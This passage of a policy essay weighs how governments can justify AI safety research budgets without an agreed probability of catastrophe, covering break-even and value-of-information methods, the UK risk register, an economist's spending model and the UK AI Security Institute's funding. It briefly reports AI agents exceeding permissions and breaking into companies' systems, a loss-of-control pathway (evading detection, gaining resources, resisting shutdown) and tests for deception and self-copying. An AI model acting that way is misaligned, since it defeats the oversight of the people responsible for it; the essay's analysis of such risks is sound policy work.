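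titotal advises against taking that figure seriously. The pattern holds over about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the calculation extends it over another seven. A slight downward curve in the data would make the answer at least 1,000 times smaller. The exponent that describes how quickly large attacks become rarer also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven powers of ten, the difference between those two values changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

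A similar calculation for AI would be based on far fewer deaths and would probably give a very low risk of extinction. It would describe the AI systems used so far, while the concern is mainly about more capable ones. Scientists have good reason to extend the curve from small asteroid impacts to large ones because both follow the same physics, but nobody has shown that a minor failure by an AI agent and a permanent loss of human control belong on the same curve.

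Incidents may be more useful as evidence about single steps toward a catastrophe. To cause one, an AI system would probably have to act without permission, avoid detection, gain access to money or computers, and keep going when people tried to stop it. Incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions show that the first step can happen, and careful records could show how often it does under particular conditions. A fault tree also needs a probability for each later step. An incident in which people stopped the agent early provides no direct evidence about what it could have done otherwise.

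## Can a research budget be justified without an agreed probability?

Asteroid and biodefense budgets grew mostly for reasons other than cost-benefit analysis. There is no agreed probability on which to base such an analysis for AI safety research, but several methods are meant to work without one.

### The break-even probability

An analyst can ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a programme to pay for itself. The answer is the break-even probability, p*:

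p* = C / (r × L)

Here C is the programme's yearly cost, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the loss if the disaster happens. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on research that removes 1 per cent of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. Then r × L is $100 billion, and the break-even probability p* is $100 million divided by $100 billion, or 0.1 per cent a year. Officials only have to decide whether the true probability is above or below that. An official who believes it is 0.2 per cent and one who believes it is 5 per cent can vote for the same budget.

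Unfortunately, r is as uncertain as the probability, and the answer changes in proportion to it.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 100% |

In the last row, the programme breaks even only if the disaster is certain. Astronomers can calculate what share of the undiscovered asteroids a new telescope should find, but estimating r for AI safety research means guessing which projects will work, whether developers will use the results, and whether companies would have made the same discoveries anyway. Some of the research could increase the risk by helping companies build more capable systems sooner. A sceptic can therefore accept a high probability of disaster and still reject the budget.

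The size of the loss matters just as much. At $10 million per life, a $10 trillion loss represents a million deaths, but the forecasting tournament asked about extinction. Counting only the 340 million people in the United States, extinction would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, and research that removed 1 per cent of the risk would break even if the annual probability of extinction were 0.0003 per cent. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 averages about 0.005 per cent a year, so the research would need to remove only about 0.06 per cent of the risk to break even.

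But the college graduates who had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 30 million. If they were right, eliminating the risk would be worth only about $1.5 million a year to Americans, and no $100 million programme could pay for itself. Break-even analysis can still work when estimates differ by a factor of ten, and often a hundred, but these two differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

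### Paying for a better estimate

Research that does not itself reduce a risk can still be worth funding if its results might change a later, more expensive decision. Decision analysts call this benefit the value of information.

Suppose a hazard will do $100 billion of damage if it is real and none if it isn't, and a safeguard against it costs $20 billion. An official who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the hazard is real will not buy the safeguard, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. Now suppose a study could establish whether the hazard is real. There is a 10 per cent chance that it will confirm the hazard, in which case the government will spend $20 billion to avoid losing $100 billion. The expected cost drops from $10 billion to $2 billion, so the study is worth up to $8 billion.

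People who disagree about how likely the hazard is can still agree to pay for the study. By the same arithmetic, the study is worth $800 million to someone who puts the chance that the hazard is real at 1 per cent, and $10 billion to someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Even an official who is 99 per cent sure that the hazard is real should pay up to $200 million, because the study might show that the safeguard is unnecessary and save its cost.

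These values assume that the study will give a clear answer and that the government will act on it. If the study has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving a clear answer, each value falls to a hundredth of its size, and the official whose estimate is 1 per cent should pay no more than $8 million. Asteroid surveys reduced uncertainty about impacts, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can do the same for the risk of extinction.

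They are more hopeful about narrower questions, and think forecasters can usefully predict AI's performance on particular tests and its economic effects. They also want governments to become more responsive to new evidence. A study of whether a safeguard stops AI agents from exceeding their permissions could change a decision about releasing a model without settling the probability of extinction. The value of information is therefore a stronger argument for testing and measurement than for long-range theoretical work, which may not produce a result in time for any particular decision.

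### Planning for a reasonable worst case

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores hazards that have never happened by the same method as floods and heatwaves. For each hazard, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once they have discounted highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. They score its impact separately, on seven scales that include deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services.

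| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

For malicious acts, analysts assess the attackers' intentions, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into one percentage. This improves on American studies of vulnerability to bioterrorism, which considered only that factor.

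Experts can agree on a wide probability range more easily than on a single figure. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a register of 95 risks. The register puts the chance of a pandemic at 5–25 per cent and rates its impact as catastrophic. It puts the chance of a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies at 1–5 per cent, although published estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ enormously.

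The method is poorly suited to the largest disasters. The top score for deaths starts just above 1,000, so an event that killed 2,000 people would score the same as one that killed everyone in the country. Discounting highly unlikely variations also removes the extreme cases, which account for most of the expected deaths from asteroids and pandemics. This matters less to emergency planners, who need stockpiles and response teams that would be useful in many kinds of disaster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool that is not intended to predict events. The scores can help show what to prepare for, but they don't include the cost of research or how much it would reduce the risk.

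AI has no score of its own. It first appeared in the register in 2023, when the Labour MP Darren Jones complained that it was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). When Jones, by then a minister, updated Parliament on the new edition in July 2026, the government still classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that does gradual damage. The government considers the usual scoring less effective for such risks, and studies possible futures and how problems affect one another. Its separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including AI.

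A loss of control over AI might be sudden, so the chronic category fits it badly. When asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, a minister replied in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the science department's own AI risk register already did. In the national register, AI mainly affects the scores of other hazards, such as cyber attacks, because departments must explain how AI could make them worse.

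AI is on the government's agenda despite the lack of a score. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, ministers promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. A policy specialist at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the promise included no timetable or obligation on developers.

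### An economist's estimate of the right budget

An economic model can calculate how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000.

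His model has a single risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a decade. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If G is total spending measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G

Jones looks for the level of spending at which another dollar spent on safety does as much good as a dollar of consumption. He gives no weight to future generations unless he says otherwise.

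| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he had chosen. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

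These results depend heavily on the ranges. Jones drew the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, so only one run in 20 had a risk below 0.1 per cent. The superforecasters' median, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.05 per cent per decade. Jones notes that if the risk were 0.1 per cent and nothing else changed, the model's recommended spending would be zero.

The main result is also hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. But he values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 years' GDP, and this spending removes two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count the cost of one year's spending against the benefit of ten. By his approximation, the first dollar spent in the main case brings about $3 of benefit. Including the cost of all ten years reduces that to about 30 cents, and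 the best amount to spend is then zero.

Even that would not show that a small research budget is a waste. The model assumes that the first million dollars buys hardly more safety than the next million, whereas a real programme could start with its most promising projects. On Jones's curve, $100 million removes about a millionth of the total risk. The break-even example assumed a hundredth, about 8,000 times as much. Jones's figure is also an assumption, so his model cannot be used to tell which is closer to the truth. He told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

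### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

In the break-even formula, the required probability gets smaller as the loss gets larger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely it is that he exists, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the losses from extinction. With a loss that large, almost any probability above zero is enough to justify the spending, and preventing extinction comes before everything else.

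People could use the argument that even a tiny chance of catastrophe justifies action to support work on almost any speculative hazard, including alien invasion. The argument can also support opposite policies. If a tiny chance that AI will destroy humanity is a reason to stop developing it, then a tiny chance that AI will save humanity from an engineered pandemic is a reason to develop it faster.

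One way to avoid this is to count only people alive now, valuing each life at the figure governments already use. Jones does this in his main case, and cites Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large sums without counting future generations. With this limit, a one-in-a-trillion yearly chance of an alien invasion that killed every American would justify spending at most $3,400 a year. The limit keeps the size of the loss from overwhelming the probability, but someone still has to defend the one-in-a-trillion estimate.

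Another difficulty is that break-even analysis compares a programme with doing nothing, while a legislature has to compare it with other uses of the money. Fifty hazards could each pass the test for a programme costing $100 million a year, and funding them all would cost $5 billion a year. A legislature could reasonably ask each group of advocates what their research would do and how anyone would know whether it had worked. AI researchers can run experiments on existing systems, but researchers studying the hazard from aliens have nothing to experiment on. These questions favour hazards that researchers can already study, even if others are more dangerous.

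Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote about law and economics, was more worried about neglect. In *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, he complained that such risks got less attention than social issues he considered far less important, including the federal deficit and drug addiction. There was so little systematic analysis that nobody had estimated what share of the government's research and development budget, then about $120 billion a year, went to protection against catastrophes. Such neglect can sustain itself, because advocates struggle to get attention without figures, and nobody will fund the work needed to produce them while the risk is ignored. Posner's example of a large increase was spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, which rose after the attacks of 2001, from $571 million in 2002 to more than $2 billion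 in 2003.

### Policies that help whatever the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, but they recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

Some AI safety research passes this test. A method that prevents an AI agent from leaking data or exceeding its permissions is useful to any business that runs one, whether or not a catastrophe is likely. Much biodefense spending had the same advantage. Research on controlling systems far more capable than people is harder to defend this way. If nobody builds such systems, or they turn out to be easy to control, much of the money will have been wasted.

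Applied strictly, though, the test rules out every pure precaution. Most people think it sensible to buy fire insurance, even though it does not help someone whose house never burns down. A less strict test would compare the costs of being wrong in each direction. If a government spends $100 million a year on research and the risk turns out to be negligible, it loses at most that amount. If it spends nothing, and the research would have removed 1 per cent of a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, it gives up $1 billion a year in expected benefit. A ban on AI development has no such limit on its cost, because nobody knows how much the technology would have been worth.

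A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Research chosen only because it is useful anyway might fail that test. Companies already have commercial reasons to pay for methods that make their products reliable, but they have less reason to pay for work that matters only in a catastrophe. The research that is easiest to justify without a probability may therefore need public money least.

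## Has AI safety research won public money, and on what grounds?

Governments have funded AI safety research without an agreed probability of the hazard. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and funds research on keeping them under control, has a planned budget of £60 million a year. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. The institute is a good case for examining why a government pays for this work, because it is well funded and ministers have explained their reasons several times.

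The British figures in the table come mainly from government announcements and plans. The American figure comes from the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). None is an audited record of spending.

| Date | Programme | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | AI infrastructure, public services and safety | Announced |
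| May 2024 | UK Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5 million | Outside research projects | Announced, with £4 million for the first phase |
| 2025–26 | AISI | £66 million | Testing and research | Planned |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | AISI | £60 million a year | Maintaining current operations | Planned |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project, run by AISI | £27 million, partly from companies and charities | Research on making AI act as intended | First grants awarded, to 60 projects |
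| October 2026 | AISI | £120 million extra | Testing, research and technical standards | Announced, with no period given |
| October 2026 | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI against biological threats | Announced |
| 2026 | AISI's US counterpart | About $10 million a year | Standards for advanced AI | Allocated |

### The first £100 million

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in the UK announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made a mostly economic case. Ministers expected AI to add billions of pounds to national income. They also cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple productivity growth, and a prediction that AI would raise global GDP by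 7 per cent over a decade. They argued that making the models safe and reliable would help the public and businesses to trust them, and so to use them.

All of these forecasts were about benefits. The government offered figures for what AI might add to the economy but none for the harm it might do. The White House's science advisers had made a similar case for nanotechnology safety research.

The taskforce also had strong political support and reported directly to the prime minister and technology secretary. The government modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Later that year Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead it. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak now said the country owed it to its children and grandchildren to make sure AI developed safely.

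The £100 million was not all for safety research. In April 2023, ministers said the taskforce would invest it in infrastructure for foundation models and in buying AI for public services. By November, when the government was hosting an international summit on AI safety, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) cited the same £100 million in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. The taskforce's research team became a permanent AI Safety Institute, and DSIT kept two of the taskforce's other jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capabilities. Neither announcement divides the £100 million between these jobs, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the initial funding for safety.

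DSIT relied much more on expert warnings to justify the institute. It wrote that "some experts" feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, admitted that the existence of some of the risks was contentious, but cited the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

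DSIT did not say how likely a loss of control was. It argued that the first step was to understand the systems better, and it wanted the institute to move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" towards the empirical. This is a value-of-information argument, but DSIT did not calculate that value. It treated the lack of good data as a reason to spend money, whereas under the legibility thesis this lack is an obstacle to funding.

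DSIT also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. This gave research on a hazard with no frequency record a regular place in a department's budget, which pandemic research has often lacked.

### From safety to security

The institute survived a change of government in 2024, but Labour ministers defended it on different grounds. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's main concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

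In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the government rejected "the doomsayers" and concentrated on harms that had already happened. He described criminals who stole $25 million by impersonating bank officials on a video call with deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. He only briefly mentioned the possibility of AI undermining human control, as one of the subjects the institute's scientists were studying.

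Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. If so, the new name changed the argument for the money more than how the money was used. Security was a sensible choice because several departments already had a duty to deal with hackers, criminals and weapons. The US Defense Department's duty to protect soldiers had supported biodefense research in a similar way. No British department had such a long-standing duty to prevent people from losing control of AI.

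The next large award came in the June 2025 spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute received £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. That is 12 per cent, slightly more than the share Maynard had wanted for nanotechnology safety research and five times the share that research received in 2024. The comparison favours Britain because the £2 billion leaves out AI research funded through other programmes. But it shows how a small budget can grow inside a much larger one that ministers want for economic reasons.

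In its research plans to 2029–30, DSIT (2025) shows AISI's budget falling from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4 per cent of the department's research budget for the period. DSIT explains the figure as the cost of maintaining current operations. By that explanation, the budget depended on what the institute already did, much as the NIH's spending on a disease depends heavily on what it spent before.

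Meanwhile, the institute's tests showed AI improving rapidly. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of results. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber security tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. The flat four-year budget did not rise with these measurements.

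The test is not decisive, because DSIT published the results in December 2025, after it had set the budget. More capable models are also not necessarily more dangerous if safeguards improve. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later model. Still, the government knew in 2025 that AI was advancing quickly, yet planned for an institute of roughly constant size.

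The department's measures of success did not include the risk of a catastrophe either. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) placed the institute under the outcome "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator was the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. Losing control of AI was not among the department's ten principal risks in March 2026, although DSIT covers such scenarios in a separate AI risk register. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models.

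### More money after the incidents of 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same summer that AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Computer Weekly reported that month that the government had decided to move AISI from DSIT into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period the money covers. If it covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, it will add £40 million a year and raise the planned budget by two-thirds. The Treasury argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other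 AI-enabled threats. It also said managing these risks would give investors the confidence to build in Britain.

AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to growing concern about the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also describes a more recent emergency on 22 October, when governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The announcement came only two days later, and the government must have needed longer than that to agree a package that included contributions from several companies.

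The summer incidents happened early enough to affect the decision, but they came in the same few months as a new prime minister, a more senior AI minister and the institute's move to the centre of government. Any of these could have led to more money, and the incidents may have increased Burnham's interest. Nobody can tell from this one increase whether the events or the politicians mattered more, and the institutional thesis is consistent with both possibilities.

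Politicians did hear one estimate of the probability of catastrophe before the announcement. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that in September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. On the same day, in answer to a question in Parliament about AI, Burnham acknowledged "risks to our national security" but said AI could also help to keep the country safe. Hubinger's estimate implies at least 690,000 expected deaths a year among Britain's 69 million people, roughly as many as now die there from all causes, so a government that believed it would have had reason to spend far more than £120 million.

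AISI gave its own public warning at the end of November, in a letter to the prime minister quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter cannot have prompted the funding increase, which came five weeks earlier, though AISI may have given ministers similar advice in private.

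Burnham treated the letter as a reason to act despite the uncertainty. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and make AI safety the priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Both commit the prime minister's time, and they make the institute's budget harder to cut while he stays in office and remains interested in the subject.

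### The same hazard in two countries

The US counterpart to AISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts its allocation at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That comparison appears to count only £60 million of British funding, about $80 million at October's exchange rate, and to leave out the extra £120 million. On these figures, Britain spends about $1.15 per person on its institute and the United States about 3 cents.

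The gap between the two countries is easier to connect with their leaders' attitudes than with a difference in evidence. Burnham wants an international agreement on keeping AI under human control, while President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a priority. Evidence is unlikely to explain the gap because a loss of control over AI would threaten both countries, and their officials can read the same forecasts and incident reports.

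But these are the budgets of two agencies, and a government can pay for AI safety research through others, such as science funders and the armed forces. The United States can also use the findings Britain publishes, so it might reasonably spend less on research even if the two countries agree about the risk.

Governments also jointly fund some of this work. The backers of Britain's alignment grants include the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Reid describes Britain as trying to be an "honest broker" in monitoring AI, whereas the European Union has regulated the technology strongly. Regulation can also support research, as it has for nanotechnology safety.

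### Were the first sums larger than for asteroids?

NASA's first sustained search for dangerous asteroids had a budget of $3 million in 1998, or about $6 million in today's money, since US consumer prices have roughly doubled. AISI's planned £60 million a year is about 13 times that, and the US centre's $10 million is less than twice as much. The taskforce's initial £100 million, worth about $125 million in 2023, was more than 20 times NASA's 1998 budget at 2023 prices, but it was a single sum and also had to pay for work other than safety.

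The asteroid search began with a good estimate of the impact rate. AI safety research had no such estimate for its hazard, yet it received at least as much public money in the United States and much more in Britain. A frequency record is therefore not necessary for public funding, and if it were a large advantage, the asteroid search should have received more in its first years.

The comparison is less useful for judging how well governments met each need. NASA's $3 million a year was more than half of what Shoemaker's committee had wanted for finding the large asteroids. The astronomers knew what equipment they needed and could say when they would have finished. Research on controlling AI has no agreed end point, so nobody can say what fraction of the job £60 million a year would pay for. The staff and computing power needed to study advanced AI may also cost more than time on an existing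 telescope.

### Money from companies and charities

Public money is only part of the funding. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the supporters of the £27 million Alignment Project, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's money. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million, mostly as free use of their models and computing power, which costs them less than the same amount in cash. These contributions are small for the companies. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* notes that Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, about 75 times the extra money for AISI, though most of that spending was on ordinary business.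 AISI also needs access to companies' models, and LBC cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A public institute that relies on companies for access and grant money may find it harder to criticise them.

### Does the money favour what officials can measure?

Even if AI safety research has won money without a frequency record, a defender of the legibility thesis could argue that ease of measurement affects which research gets funded. Testers can count the hacking tasks a model completes or score its answers to questions about dangerous viruses. It is much harder to measure whether a future system will pursue the goals its developers intended. If the defender is right, we would expect capability tests to receive more money than alignment research.

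In October 2026 the government announced £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, together about eleven times the £27 million available for alignment grants. These are the largest recent sums, but most of the money is not for studying AI models. The cyber money will pay for AI tools that find weaknesses in computer systems and defend them. Some of the biosecurity work is pandemic research with a new source of money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccine development, whether or not AI played any part in causing an outbreak.

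AISI's own budget would be a better test, but DSIT's plan doesn't break it down. The alignment grants are the clearest separate sum. If AISI and its partners paid out the £27 million over three years, that would be £9 million a year, or 15 per cent of the institute's planned budget. Some of that money comes from outside government. AISI counts both its own staff's work and more than £15 million in grant funding as research on solutions. Alignment grants are therefore probably a small part of its spending, but the share spent on solutions could be larger than the grants suggest, depending on the cost of its in-house work on control.

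The two kinds of research also overlap. In 2023 DSIT gave the institute four areas to evaluate: dangerous uses of AI, its effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. To evaluate loss of control, the institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt when people tried to intervene. These tests measure abilities, but their results are also evidence about whether people could keep a system under control.

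If capability tests do get most of the money, the reason may not be that they are easier to measure. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Universities and companies can do alignment research without that knowledge. The intelligence agencies, the police and the armed forces also have obvious uses for cyber and biological tests. The institutional thesis therefore also predicts that capability tests would get most of the money.

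The treatment of bias research helps to separate the two explanations. Researchers can measure some kinds of bias quite easily, for example by giving a model the same job application under different names and comparing its answers. In 2023 DSIT listed biased outputs among the harms the institute would study, and said that chatbots had already given biased advice. When Kyle renamed the institute in 2025, DSIT announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its scientists should not be deciding what counted as bias. Research on bias had data and existing harms to study, but it no longer suited the minister's view of what the institute was for.

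Alignment research, by contrast, received funding a year later, although its main benefit lies in future systems. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* warns that without progress, more powerful models could act in ways that are hard to anticipate or control, but most of its argument is again about trust. Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The UK government gave similar reasons for a separate fund, partly for research on human oversight of autonomous systems, which it said would increase confidence in AI and help raise productivity.

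Such schemes can be modest. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the first £4 million of the Systemic Safety Grants was to support around 20 projects, or about £200,000 each. The Alignment Project's average is higher, but its first 60 projects would average £450,000 each only if they received the whole £27 million, leaving nothing for the second round.

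### Are the budgets small because the risk is hard to quantify?

AISI's £60 million a year is much less than the $1.6 billion that the NIH spent each year on biodefense research after 2004, and a tiny fraction of the expected losses implied by many forecasts of AI catastrophe. Ministers who distrust those forecasts have no figure to justify a much larger sum to the Treasury, so uncertainty may well limit the budget.

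But research on well-measured hazards can have small budgets too, as it does for COPD and very large eruptions. AISI's planned yearly budget is about twice what NASA spent on planetary defense in 2024, excluding its new space telescope. Biodefense research funding grew to billions before anyone had formally estimated the risk.

AISI's budget may be small for more ordinary reasons. The institute is only a few years old, and it competes for specialists with very rich companies that do much of the safety research on their own models. The October increase came without an agreed probability of catastrophe, so the lack of one did not set a firm limit on what ministers would spend.
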